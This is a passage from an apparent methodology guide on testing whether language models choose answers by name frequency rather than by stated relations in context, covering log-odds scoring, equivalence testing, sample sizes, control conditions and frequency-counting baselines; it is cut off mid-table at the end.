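Adding twenty copies of "Marrow owns a boat" raises r to 10, but if the answer changes, the cause might be the repetition of the whole sentence and not of the name. Writing twenty different sentences about Marrow avoids this, but it also makes Marrow the best-described person in the text. Paraphrases such as "A boat belongs to Marrow" are a compromise, because they change the wording without adding a fact.

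The main series should probably repeat the name in different sentences, because that is how a frequent name usually appears in real text. A second series can use verbatim copies, as Fouilhé and colleagues did when they repeated a false claim 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. If only the copies change the answer, the model is responding more to repeated sentences than to the frequency of the name. Schuster and colleagues made a similar distinction by testing both a repeated table from one account and a prompt in which two different sources agreed.

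It also matters whether the added mentions all name one person. Ten sentences about Marrow give r = 5. Ten sentences that each name a different person add just as many mentions, but each person's ratio to Tarn is only 0.5. If both contexts lower accuracy equally, the drop comes from the number of competing mentions and has little to do with Marrow's frequency.

There is some evidence that having many different candidates can itself cause errors. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a team's attempt to write questions that would fool a question-answering model. The team's anecdotal observation was that distractors worked best when the passage contained many candidates of the right type and the right answer wasn't the most prominent one. Liu's results are firmer, though they involve false claims. At a fixed 2,048 tokens, one sentence with a wrong code for the same thing typically reduced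 the probability Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the right code by a factor of about 4, and six or more such sentences reduced it by a factor of about 31. The wrong codes were presumably mostly different from one another, so the harm grew without any one false answer becoming frequent.

Raw accuracy can exaggerate the harm from many distractors, because a model that guesses at random is right half the time when choosing between Tarn and Marrow, but only one time in eleven with ten distractors. For this comparison, the tester should also offer the same two answers, Tarn and one distractor, in both contexts, and include mentions in the options when calculating r.

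## Measuring the effect and deciding what counts as immunity

Accuracy falls when a model makes more mistakes of any kind, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is choosing the repeated name. Steady accuracy is weak evidence of immunity unless the tester knows how large an effect the test could have missed.

### Four outcomes to count separately

A response can be the true answer, the distractor, another wrong answer, or a refusal to choose. Suppose accuracy falls from 96% at r = 1 to 80% at r = 10 (invented numbers). If distractor answers rise from 2% to 18%, the extra mentions of Marrow are probably causing the model to choose it. If distractor answers stay at 2% and refusals make up the difference, the extra sentences lower accuracy without making the model choose Marrow more often.

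Gautam and colleagues sorted the errors in their pronoun experiments into those that repeated the distractor's pronoun, those that matched the model's answer without any context, and all others. They excluded cases where the distractor was also the no-context answer, because either could have caused the error. The first two kinds made up 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. In decoder-only models, the design behind most current chatbots, the share of errors that repeated the distractor rose as sentences were added and levelled off just below 85%. In encoder-only models, which read a text in both directions at once, that share fell, and more of the errors matched the no-context answer. In *GRUFF*, the German version, the vast majority of errors also repeated the distractor.

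The tester should report distractor answers as a share of all answers, because their share of errors can rise while the number of errors falls.

Other errors can increase just because the text is longer. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on texts of about 1,000 or 25,000 words that contained two conflicting answers to a question. Some models gave neither answer more often when the text was longer.

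Refusal rates vary widely between models. Schuster and colleagues added a third option, "Can't be answered", when they repeated their experiment on conflicting tables. When neither table had a source, the option's average probability was 0.2% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and 59.4% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The instructions about refusing should therefore be the same at every ratio. The tester should also decide in advance how to score an answer that names both people, and read a sample of answers by hand, since a program that extracts answers can return a name the model mentioned only to reject it.

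### Written answers and answer probabilities

A written answer shows which candidate the model chose but not how close the choice was. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) put a false statement about a country's official language before each of 500 questions. Some statements made the false language much more probable without changing the model's answer. In another experiment, contradictory information had more influence at the start or end of the context than in the middle, but this difference was visible only in the probabilities.

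Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, provide a more extreme example. They trained 75 small models on an artificial language in which a document states an old value several times and then a new value once. The right answer is the new value, which is always both the latest and the rarest. Every model was at least 99.9% accurate. They then edited the documents so that the new value appeared many times and the old one only once, which left the right answer unchanged. Among three models that differed only in their random seed, repeating the right answer made it less likely, relative to the old value, in 9.8% of documents for one, 47.7% for another and 97.7% for the third. The result shows that models with near-perfect accuracy can respond to repetition in opposite ways, though these models are tiny and their language is artificial.

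The most useful measure is therefore the log-odds of the true answer over the distractor:

log-odds = ln [P(Tarn) / P(Marrow)]

This is the margin used earlier to cancel out a preference for one name. It is better than Marrow's probability alone because merely mentioning Marrow could make it more probable without making Tarn less probable. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sentence becomes more probable as an answer after it appears in the prompt, even if it is false, and that true and false statements also raise each other's probability.

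Many experimenters read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, which can be misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a response that starts "A possible answer could be C", whose first token could be mistaken for a choice of option A. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b scored 30.2% on the MMLU knowledge test by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while a Mistral model scored 53.2% and 53.6%. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the mismatch between first token and written answer persisted even when they forced answers to begin with an option letter.

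Scoring the whole answer is safer. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, such as "(A)", and averages the results over both orders of the options. The tester should also check the two candidates' combined probability. If Tarn and Marrow together have only 2%, their log-odds compare two answers the model would almost never give.

Some models don't provide probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) lists Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and two reasoning models among those that didn't at the time. For these models, the tester can ask each question several times and count the answers, though this is much less precise. Even if the model gives the true answer twenty times out of twenty, it could have a 14% chance of giving the distractor. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that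 controls randomness, just to reduce noise. At temperature zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so a 51% preference for Tarn looks the same as a 99% preference.

### What different ways of choosing predict

A model that always takes the commonest candidate would switch at r = 1, where the two names tie. A model that chooses in proportion to mentions would give the true answer with probability

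T / (T + D) = 1 / (1 + r)

T and D are the mentions of the true answer and the distractor. If a model uses content alone, r has no effect. The table compares these predictions with an invented model that uses both content and frequency.

| r | Always the commonest | In proportion to mentions | Content alone (starting at 98%) | Both (a = 4, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 98% | 98.2% |
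| 2 | 0% | 33% | 98% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 98% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 9% | 98% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 98% | 35.3% |

The last column comes from a simple choice model:

ln [P(true) / P(distractor)] = a − b ln r, for r above 0

The value a is the log-odds when both names appear equally often, so it measures how strongly everything except frequency favours Tarn. The value b measures sensitivity to frequency, so the curve is flat when b = 0. The formula reduces to 1/(1 + r) when a = 0 and b = 1. If a = 0 and b is very large, the model nearly always picks the most common name.

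Psychologists use an equation of the same form for animals choosing between two sources of reward. According to *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, animals often divide their responses in proportion to the rewards each option has produced, which corresponds to 1/(1 + r). *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives the logarithmic form, in which one parameter measures sensitivity and the other measures bias towards one option. Sensitivity in animals is typically about 0.8. These findings are not evidence about language models, but attention could produce a similar curve because it averages over earlier tokens.

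The condition with no Marrow sentences has to stay outside the fit because ln 0 is undefined, so it remains a separate baseline.

The flip ratio is the value of r at which the two answers are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero:

0 = a − b ln r

ln r = a / b

r = exp(a / b)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the flip ratio is exp(4), or about 55. This model gives the true answer 84.5% of the time at r = 10, which many testers would consider a good score, but only 35% of the time at r = 100. It is as sensitive to frequency as a model that chooses in proportion to mentions. It does better than that model at r = 10 only because the content strongly favors Tarn.

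Written answers at temperature zero would hide the effect. If every item had a = 4 and b = 1, the model would answer Tarn every time at r = 10 and Marrow every time at r = 100. Real items differ in a, so their written answers would switch at different ratios, and the average curve would slope. Because items differ in a, the tester should also calculate the log-odds for each item before averaging. Log-odds of 6 and 0 average 3, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives about 1.1.

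The formula also assumes that only the ratio of Marrow to Tarn sentences matters. The extra context with 20 Marrow sentences and 4 Tarn sentences tests this assumption. With a = 4, b = 1 and r = 5, the formula predicts 91.6% true answers. If the model responded only to the number of Marrow mentions, it would give 84.5% true answers, the same as with 20 Marrow sentences and 2 Tarn sentences.

### How far to trust a flip ratio

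A flip ratio well beyond the tested range is a guess. There is good reason to doubt the formula's implication that enough mentions will eventually overcome any head start. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* proves that, under certain assumptions about the model and with an unlimited context, repeating the same block of text moves the model's preference towards a fixed limit. If that limit favours Tarn, no amount of repetition changes the answer.

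In the experiments with six models, some answers changed almost immediately, some only after many repetitions, and some not at all. The researchers estimated the limits from the models' internal states and used them to predict whether an answer would change after 500 to 1,000 repetitions. These predictions were right about 80% to 86% of the time on average. The repeated text in the experiments asserted an answer, but the proof covers any fixed block of repeated text, so it should also apply to copies of "Marrow owns a boat". It doesn't cover many different sentences about Marrow.

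A tester who stops at r = 10 should therefore report an extrapolated flip ratio of 55 as "above 10" and give the extrapolated figure separately, if at all. Items that never flip should also stay in the results. Naphade measured how many opposing documents it took to reverse a model's initial answer, up to ten. With paraphrases of one document, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 69.8% of questions, after an average of 1.67 documents. That average leaves out the other 30.2%, so it makes the model look easier to sway than it was. The median flip ratio across all items is more informative, if at least half of them flip.

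### Why a non-significant drop isn't immunity

Suppose a tester runs 40 items, and the model answers Tarn on 38 of them at r = 1 and on 35 at r = 10. Three items switch from Tarn to Marrow and none switch the other way. An exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.25, so the drop isn't statistically significant. But this doesn't show that the model is immune, because the results are also consistent with a true drop of about 15 percentage points.

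Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can rule out effects larger than a chosen size. In the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out effects above the margin, and the other does the same for effects below its negative. With the usual 5% threshold, both tests pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative margin and the margin.

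Lakens notes that one test is enough when only effects in one direction matter. Both tests are advisable for distractor injection, because a model that becomes more likely to answer Tarn as Marrow's mentions increase may be avoiding the frequent name, which isn't immunity either.

The hardest decision is how wide to make the margin. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests basing it on the effect that a theory predicts. For example, if a 0.3-unit change in a muscle's acidity would explain its fatigue, a margin of 0.1 is small enough to rule out acidity as a sufficient explanation.

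If a model chose answers in proportion to their mentions, b would be 1, and the log-odds of a true answer would fall by ln 10, or 2.3, between r = 1 and r = 10. A margin of 0.23 would limit b to 0.1. With a = 4 and b = 0.1, true answers would fall only from 98.2% to 97.7% over that range. Setting the limit at one tenth of the proportional effect is a judgment, not an established standard, and someone worried about deliberate manipulation at very high ratios might want a stricter limit.

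The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises, because otherwise it is easy to choose one that the results happen to fit. To claim immunity over the whole range, the tester should compare every higher ratio with r = 1 and require all the intervals to fall inside the margin.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls the three possible verdicts separable, equivalent and undetermined. The result of the 40-item test is undetermined. A difference can also be statistically detectable and still fall within the margin. On the English and Korean puzzles in *NOLLI* (2026), all 12 models performed equivalently in both languages within a margin of 10 percentage points, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points.

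*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin the data support instead of choosing one. That margin is worth reporting alongside the verdict so that readers can apply a stricter standard if they want to.

### How many items are enough

The analysis should compare each item with itself across ratios. Some items are harder than others at every ratio, and subtracting an item's log-odds at r = 10 from its log-odds at r = 1 removes that variation. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5.

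From the approximation in Lakens, a paired equivalence test with 80% power, a 5% threshold and no true effect needs about

n = 8.6 × (SD / margin)²

items, where SD is the standard deviation of the change from item to item. If the log-odds change by a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.23 requires about 160 items. Written answers usually need many more. If 10% of items change their answer between the two ratios, equally often in each direction, a margin of 2 percentage points requires more than 2,100 items. Even careful studies can fall short. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) set a margin of 0.02 in advance, but some of its comparisons could not have met it even with an observed difference of exactly zero. Reliable equivalence would have taken test sets about four to seven times larger.

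The lighthouse item counts as one item, though it produces eight prompts (four sentence orders, each with Tarn and Marrow in both roles). These prompts share a story, so the model's answers to them will tend to agree. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error about three times larger for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. A common remedy is to resample whole items when calculating the confidence interval, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of a question.

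The usual formula for a confidence interval is also unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that intervals based on the normal distribution are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is most obvious when a model never answers with the distractor, because the formula then gives an interval of zero width.

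The rule of three is a simple alternative for that case. If the true rate of distractor answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the upper 95% limit. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With 0 distractor answers in 300 independent items, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the 300 answers came from 38 items, most of them in eight versions, and all versions of an item always gave the same result, the limit would be 3/38, or about 8%.

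Even the 1% limit applies only to the ratio tested and the way the model produced its answers. The model with a = 4 and b = 1 would give 0 distractor answers in 300 at r = 10 and temperature zero, but its log-odds would show its full sensitivity to frequency.

### What else can keep the curve flat

If a model passes, the tester can say that adding bare mentions of Marrow changed the model's preference by less than the margin, for items like these and over the ratios tested. The result doesn't cover repeated false claims about the lighthouse. It also doesn't show that the model worked out who repaired the lighthouse, because a curve can be flat for other reasons.

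**Prior knowledge.** A model that remembers the answer from training doesn't need the context. The check without the context and the role swap should both catch this. The risk may be greater with larger models. Naphade found that their answers generally moved less from their starting point when given new documents, so a flat curve on real facts could reflect a stronger memory of the answer.

A ceiling effect can hide the change if only accuracy is measured. With a = 8 and b = 1, the true answer's probability is 99.97% at r = 1 and 99.67% at r = 10. Accuracy looks flat, but the log-odds fall by 2.3, the same amount as when a = 4. There can also be a floor effect, because a model that is already guessing at r = 1 may have little preference left to lose. The tester should therefore report the starting level along with the slope.

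When the positions are balanced, a model that always repeats the first name scores 50%, but its curve is still flat, so the tester should look at each arrangement separately. Log-odds don't solve this problem. Early in training, Liao and Liang's models copied whatever value stood at a certain distance from the end, and their log-odds seemed to show a clear response to frequency even though they had not yet learned to look up the answer.

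The curve can also stay flat because the model matches words in the question to words in the text, so the tester should reword the question. Associations between words can have the same effect. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that a model could solve one of their items, about a janitor and a child, just because "janitor" goes with "mop". Using invented people with no stated occupation removes most of these associations.

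Testing a narrow range of ratios can make a model look more robust than it is. The model with a flip ratio of 55 would look fairly robust in a test that stopped at 5, especially if the tester recorded only written answers. Adding a few items at r = 50 or 100 is a simple check, although these need longer contexts, and their r = 1 versions must be equally long.

A model may give a name less weight because it appears suspiciously often. Schuster and colleagues told models that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice", which weakened the effect of a repeated table but usually didn't eliminate it. With further training and a prompt about credibility, they reduced the effect by up to 79.2% in a small Gemma model. Discounting copies is sensible in those experiments because they repeated claims. When names are merely mentioned, a model that discounts the frequent one is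 still using frequency, but in the opposite direction, and this could cancel out a pull towards Marrow. The items in which the tester repeats the true answer are the best way to detect this discounting.

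## Controls that separate frequency from relational content

If the frequency curve falls, something about the extra sentences made the model less likely to answer Tarn. The cause may not be the number of times they name Marrow, since at least two other explanations also predict a falling curve, even in a test that controls length and position.

### Why a falling curve doesn't prove counting

The first is interference between similar facts. To answer the lighthouse question, the model has to find the sentence about the repair among many others about people. Every added sentence names Marrow, and the model could confuse any of them with the right one. A model that sometimes took the name from a random sentence would answer Marrow more often as r rose, without ever comparing how often the two names appear.

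Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, found what looks like a large effect of this kind. Their dataset, WikiHop, has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. BiDAF, a neural reading system of the time, got 81.2% right when it read only the paragraphs leading to the right answer, and 54.5% when it also read the others, which mention false candidates of the right type. BiDAF probably wasn't counting mentions, because it was trained on WikiHop questions, and the most frequently mentioned candidate in WikiHop is right about as often as a random one.

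Repeating a name within one sentence helps to test whether the model is counting mentions or confusing similar sentences (interference). "Marrow moored Marrow's boat behind Marrow's house" mentions Marrow three times but gives the model only one sentence to confuse with the correct one. If it lowers the log-odds of Tarn, the correct answer, as much as three ordinary sentences about Marrow do, counting is the better explanation. Under interference, "Marrow repaired the Dorn lighthouse" should also lower those log-odds more than "Marrow owns a boat" does, whereas under counting the two should have the same effect.

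The other explanation is that the model weighs evidence sensibly. This is most obvious when the added sentences make claims about the answer, which is why Schuster and colleagues tested agreement between sources separately from mere repetition. But even bare mentions may carry a little evidence, because people tend to ask about the characters a text discusses most. For a reader who combines that expectation with what the text says,

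ln [P(Tarn) / P(Marrow)] = (evidence from the text) + (expectation before reading closely)

and the second term falls as r rises. The choice model from the previous section, a − b ln r, has the same form, so the slope b can't show why frequency matters. The controls below test whether the relation in the text determines the answer, and how much frequency adds. Working out how the model does either takes interventions on its internals.

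### Crossing the relation with the counts

The basic control independently varies who repaired the lighthouse and whose name appears more often. Suppose one name appears 20 times and the other appears twice. The last column gives the log-odds of Tarn over Marrow for the invented model with a = 4 and b = 1.

| Who repaired it | More frequent name | Content alone predicts | Counting alone predicts | Log-odds of Tarn, using both |
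|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | Tarn | Tarn | Tarn | +6.3 |
| Tarn | Marrow | Tarn | Marrow | +1.7 |
| Marrow | Tarn | Marrow | Tarn | −1.7 |
| Marrow | Marrow | Marrow | Marrow | −6.3 |

The two hypotheses predict different answers only in the two middle rows, but all four rows are useful for measuring the effects. Changing who did the repair while keeping the counts fixed moves the log-odds by 8.0, and changing which name is more frequent while keeping the repairer fixed moves them by 4.6.

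The two differences for frequency (first row minus second, third minus fourth) are equal here because the invented influences add together, which they may not do in a real model. If frequency matters much more when Marrow did the repair, the tester should report the two differences separately and check for a problem with the names.

### One relevant or irrelevant sentence

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a related experiment that independently varies the content and placement of an added sentence. Open models were given a question and short profiles of several candidates. Each model picked one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. For example, Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death.

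Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and asked the question again. A control condition instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In the film example, the control sentence described *The Hole in the Wall* as a season of Chile's second football division. The subject of both sentences was the candidate or a pronoun for it, so the two conditions mention the candidate about equally often but give different information about it.

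In the main four-option experiment, with 387 items and three models, only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the edited candidate in 25 items, and only the irrelevant one did so in 7 (odds ratio 3.57, p = 0.021 after correction for twelve comparisons). Content therefore seems to matter beyond the added mention, but the evidence isn't strong. The same comparison was not significant with three other models (10 items against 6) or with six options after correction (32 against 15). The relevant sentences also read more naturally, and in the third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

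The irrelevant sentence produced the clearest result. With six options, Rastogi placed the same sentence either in the rejected candidate's profile or in the profile of a candidate the model had never mentioned. Out of about 550 items, the sentence changed the model's choice only when it was in the rejected candidate's profile in 36, and only when it was in the other candidate's profile in 9 (corrected p = 0.0008). One possible reason is that the rejected candidate was often the runner-up, so a small disturbance was enough to put it ahead. Its average probability before any edit was 0.140, against 0.060 for the other candidate. Rastogi could test this explanation properly only in Llama, and there were too few items to settle it.

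In distractor injection, even a sentence with no bearing on the question can change the answer, especially when it is about someone the model was already close to choosing. Tests should therefore include a version in which the extra sentences are about someone the model was unlikely to choose.

Rastogi also shows how much an answer-reading program can distort such results. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, the original program returned a candidate the model had rejected. For example, if a response chose option E and then explained why A was wrong, the program recorded A. With this error, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant after statistical correction, instead of four.

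### Deleting the relation but keeping the names

In this control, the tester replaces "Tarn repaired the Velm lighthouse" with a sentence of the same length that names Tarn but is unrelated to repairs, such as one about Tarn's coat. Each candidate name appears as often as before, but the text no longer answers the question. A model that uses content should decline to answer, or at least lose its preference for Tarn, while one that only counts should give the same answer as before.

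Models often answer even when the context is insufficient. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports tests on puzzles about unfamiliar languages, from which researchers removed one example that the solution depends on. Models almost never abstained, even when the instructions told them to do so if the context was insufficient. If the model has to name someone, Marrow is a reasonable guess, so answering Marrow after the deletion doesn't show that the model chose by frequency before it.

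The change in the log-odds is more informative than the answer. At r = 10, the invented model with a = 4 and b = 1 has log-odds of 1.7 and answers Tarn 84.5% of the time. If only the deleted sentence made the model favor Tarn, the log-odds fall to −2.3 and Tarn's share to 9%. A model that chooses in proportion to mentions has log-odds of −2.3 both before and after the deletion. The two models behave identically without the relation, so only the drop of 4 shows that the first model had been using it.

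A model may also have a default answer that depends on neither content nor counts. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), a model that chooses from fixed options judged sentiment in documents with all the evidence removed. It gave the same answer, out of three options, 90.7% of the time. A further-trained version had a different default, which it gave 100% of the time. The tester should therefore run the deletion with each name as the more frequent one, to see whether the answer changes with the counts or stays the same.

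The deletion needs its own control, because any edit can disturb the model. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *TPBench*, asked models for the current value of something a user had changed during a dialogue, such as a price. Deleting the turn with the change sharply lowered accuracy, while deleting an irrelevant turn by the same speaker, matched for length and position, left it unchanged. Because later turns often repeat the answer, they also tested deleting every turn that stated it. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) uses a similar "sham" deletion, which removes the passage closest in length that doesn't contain the answer. However, its 64 items were ones where removing the right passage had already changed the result in earlier runs. Using such items is fair for checking whether an effect repeats, but would exaggerate its size in a new test.

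When a question is about real facts, models often give the same answer after a key sentence is deleted from the context. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, deleted a key sentence and, separately, an equally long unimportant one from the context of questions based on Wikipedia. In 63% to 78% of pairs, neither deletion changed the answer. On another dataset, models repeated 18% to 22% of their correct answers when the context officially no longer contained enough information. The models could have remembered the answers or inferred them from the remaining context, which is another reason to use fictional items.

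Lei and Liu also found that the probability of the original answer can be a poor guide to which deleted sentence mattered. In pairs where neither deletion changed the answer, deleting the key sentence lowered that probability more than deleting the unimportant one only 53.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their own measure, which compares the whole pattern of scores the model gives to possible next tokens, identified the key deletion in 82.7% of pairs. If a deletion doesn't change the log-odds of Tarn over Marrow, a tester could use this measure to check whether the deletion affected the model in some other way.

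### Swapping the roles with the counts held constant

Comparing the second and fourth rows of the crossed table already swaps the roles, because Marrow is the frequent name in both and only the repairer changes. A stricter version keeps all the words the same. Suppose the context contains these invented sentences:

> Tarn repaired the Velm lighthouse. Marrow painted a picture of the Velm lighthouse.

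The tester swaps the two names in these sentences and leaves the rest of the context unchanged. The answer should change if the model uses content, but not if it counts names or looks only at which words the text contains.

A model could still pass by picking the name nearest to "repaired". To rule this out, the tester can put both names in one sentence and vary its form. In "Tarn repaired the Velm lighthouse for Marrow", the repairer's name is next to the verb. In "The Velm lighthouse was repaired for Marrow by Tarn", the other name is closer. If the model gives the right name in both forms, and again with the names swapped, neither the counts nor the distance from the verb can explain its answers.

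Zhou's experiments on order of mention use a design that could extend the swap to more people. Each context states what four people eat. The design rotates the foods among the people and separately rotates the order of the facts, so every person and every food appears in every position. This takes 4 × 4 = 16 contexts for each set of names, instead of the 576 needed to cover every combination of assignment and order. A tester could use the same rotation with four possible repairers and add a fixed number of extra mentions of one of them.

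### Replacing names with arbitrary symbols

Replacing Tarn with K4 and Marrow with K7 throughout can detect whether the names themselves affect the model's answers, through prior knowledge or associations. The counts and relations stay the same, so a model that uses content should answer K4 wherever it used to answer Tarn, and a model that counts should choose whichever symbol is more frequent. The curve should stay the same in either case, so this control can't distinguish content use from counting.

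*Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which models read a list of dated events, such as past Super Bowl winners, and predicted the next entry. One version of the list named the people, places and types of event, and the other replaced those names with arbitrary numbers. With the open model GPT-J, the share of correct first choices differed between the two versions by only about 0.4 percentage points on average across the datasets.

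Lee and colleagues concluded that the models relied on patterns in the list and didn't need prior knowledge of what the names meant. That seems right for GPT-J, but the result doesn't show which patterns it used. A program that picked the most frequent entry would also score the same with names and numbers. The finding may not hold for chat models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one they tested, got 18.6% right with names and 16.2% with numbers. All these models are several generations old.

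Replacing names with symbols can also make the task itself easier or harder. Welbl and colleagues replaced WikiHop's candidate answers with 100 placeholder tokens, reassigned at random for each question. BiDAF scored 54.5% with the placeholders and 42.9% with the real names. They attribute the gain to the placeholders being single tokens from a short list, which are easier to select than names of several words. In MedHop, their drug-interaction dataset, every drug already had a one-word identifier, and the placeholders lowered BiDAF's score from 47.8% to 33.7%. The tester should use symbols with as many tokens as the names they replace, and compare the slopes of the two frequency curves as well as their heights.

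### Running a program that only counts

The last control is a short program that counts the candidates' names in each context and returns the most frequent one. It gets exactly half of the crossed items right, the ones where the repairer's name is also the more frequent. The tester compares the program's answers with the model's item by item, because two systems can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

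With two candidates, every wrong answer in the conflicting cells matches the program's answer, so the agreement isn't evidence that the model chooses by frequency. Adding a third candidate makes the agreement informative. In an invented example, Tarn did the repair, Marrow is mentioned 20 times, a third person, Pell, is mentioned twice, and the model makes 20 errors. If it chose between the wrong names in proportion to their mentions, it would name Marrow about 18 times and Pell about twice. If the errors split evenly, the model is losing track of who did the repair, but mention counts don't determine which wrong name it gives.

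Dataset builders have long used programs that answer by frequency alone to check whether their questions can be answered without reading the text. In 2015, researchers released two large sets of questions about CNN and Daily Mail articles, in which a system had to fill in a name missing from a summary sentence. The most frequent name in the article was the right answer for 30.5% of the CNN questions and 25.6% of the Daily Mail ones. With about 26 names per article, random guessing would be right roughly 4% of the time. The researchers had replaced the names with arbitrary identifiers, which made it hard to answer from prior knowledge but didn't change how often each name appeared.

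Some reading systems had a form of counting built in. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) reports that, during training, the version of BiDAF for the CNN and Daily Mail datasets added up the probabilities of every appearance of a name, so a more frequent name had more terms in its total. *NewsQA* (2016) cites a finding that the questions in these datasets required only limited reasoning.

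Later datasets tried to make such shortcuts less useful. Who-did-What, as *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016) describes it, took each question from a different article about the same events, kept the real names, and used simple baselines to filter the questions. Welbl and colleagues compared two kinds of frequency baseline on WikiHop and MedHop, which give these percentages of correct answers:

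| Rule | WikiHop | WikiHop, placeholders | MedHop | MedHop, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| Most mentioned in the documents | 10.6 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Most common answer in training, by question type | 38.8 | 12.0 | 58.4 | 10.4 |

Counting mentions in the documents was close to useless, but guessing the most common answer in the training questions outperformed BiDAF on MedHop. Replacing answers with placeholders removed this advantage, because the same answer had a different symbol in each question.

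Welbl and colleagues also limited each answer to 0.1% of the WikiHop questions and removed many questions where the presence of a particular document predicted the answer. A rule that used this cue scored 74.6% before the filtering and 36.7% after it. The filtering reduced the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738.

### How strong the counting program should be

A model that beats one simple rule may still be using a slightly better one. On a dataset of political events, Lee and colleagues found that picking the most frequent past entry was right 24.3% of the time and picking the most recent was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the larger open model GPT-NeoX. Removing the dates lowered the models' scores, and shuffling the events lowered them further. Neither change affects a program that only counts, so the models were evidently doing more than that. Their advantage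 was smaller when the right answer only had to be among the top ten. The frequency rule met that standard for 53.2% of questions, and GPT-NeoX met it for 56.5% with one version of the prompt and 48.2% with another.

A model could also beat both the frequency rule and the recency rule by combining them. *History Repeats Itself* (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the footballer Marta, who played four seasons for Umeå IK and then one for Los Angeles Sol. The frequency rule would predict Umeå as her next club, while the recency rule would predict Los Angeles. The paper's program counts past events but can give recent ones more weight, and the weighting differs by relation. Without any training phase, it ranked first or third on three of five datasets against 11 specialized methods. A comparable program for distractor injection would give extra weight to names near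 the end of the context.

The tester also has to decide what the program counts. *TKGB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that replays frequent past combinations reached 81.2% of the leading model's average score on similar forecasting tests. But the program looks first for answers that have occurred with the same subject and relation. Given the lighthouse text, it would look for people who had repaired the Velm lighthouse and answer Tarn, so agreeing with it would hardly count against a model.

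*Writability and the Pathway* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of adding facts to a model's memory, used a rule between these extremes. The rule gives the most frequent answer for the relation and ignores the subject. In the lighthouse test, ten sentences about Marrow repairing the Dorn lighthouse would make it give the wrong answer, but ten about Marrow's boat would not. Running all three kinds of program shows how much of the question a model must use to produce its pattern of answers.

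Correlation with frequency is weaker evidence than a match with such a program's predictions. In *The One-Word Census*, the models' answers in a category correlated with how common the words are in text corpora. The correlation averaged 0.30 and was positive in 82 of 95 categories. But the models' favorite answers were far more dominant than they would be if the models chose words in proportion to corpus frequency. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers when the models had to name a vegetable. When asked for any word at all, they most often chose "serendipity", which ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words they gave. The census concerns frequency in training text, but the same comparison works for how often an answer appears in a context.

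### What each pattern of results permits

No single control is decisive, so the conclusion has to come from the pattern of results across them. The tests in the table use invented names, balanced positions and bare mentions unless otherwise noted.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The answer follows the relation in all four cells, and changing the counts moves the log-odds by less than the margin | The model uses the relation, or a cue that goes with it, and is immune to frequency over the tested ratios |
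| The answer follows the relation in all four cells, but the log-odds shift towards the more frequent name | Content decides the answer, and frequency influences it |
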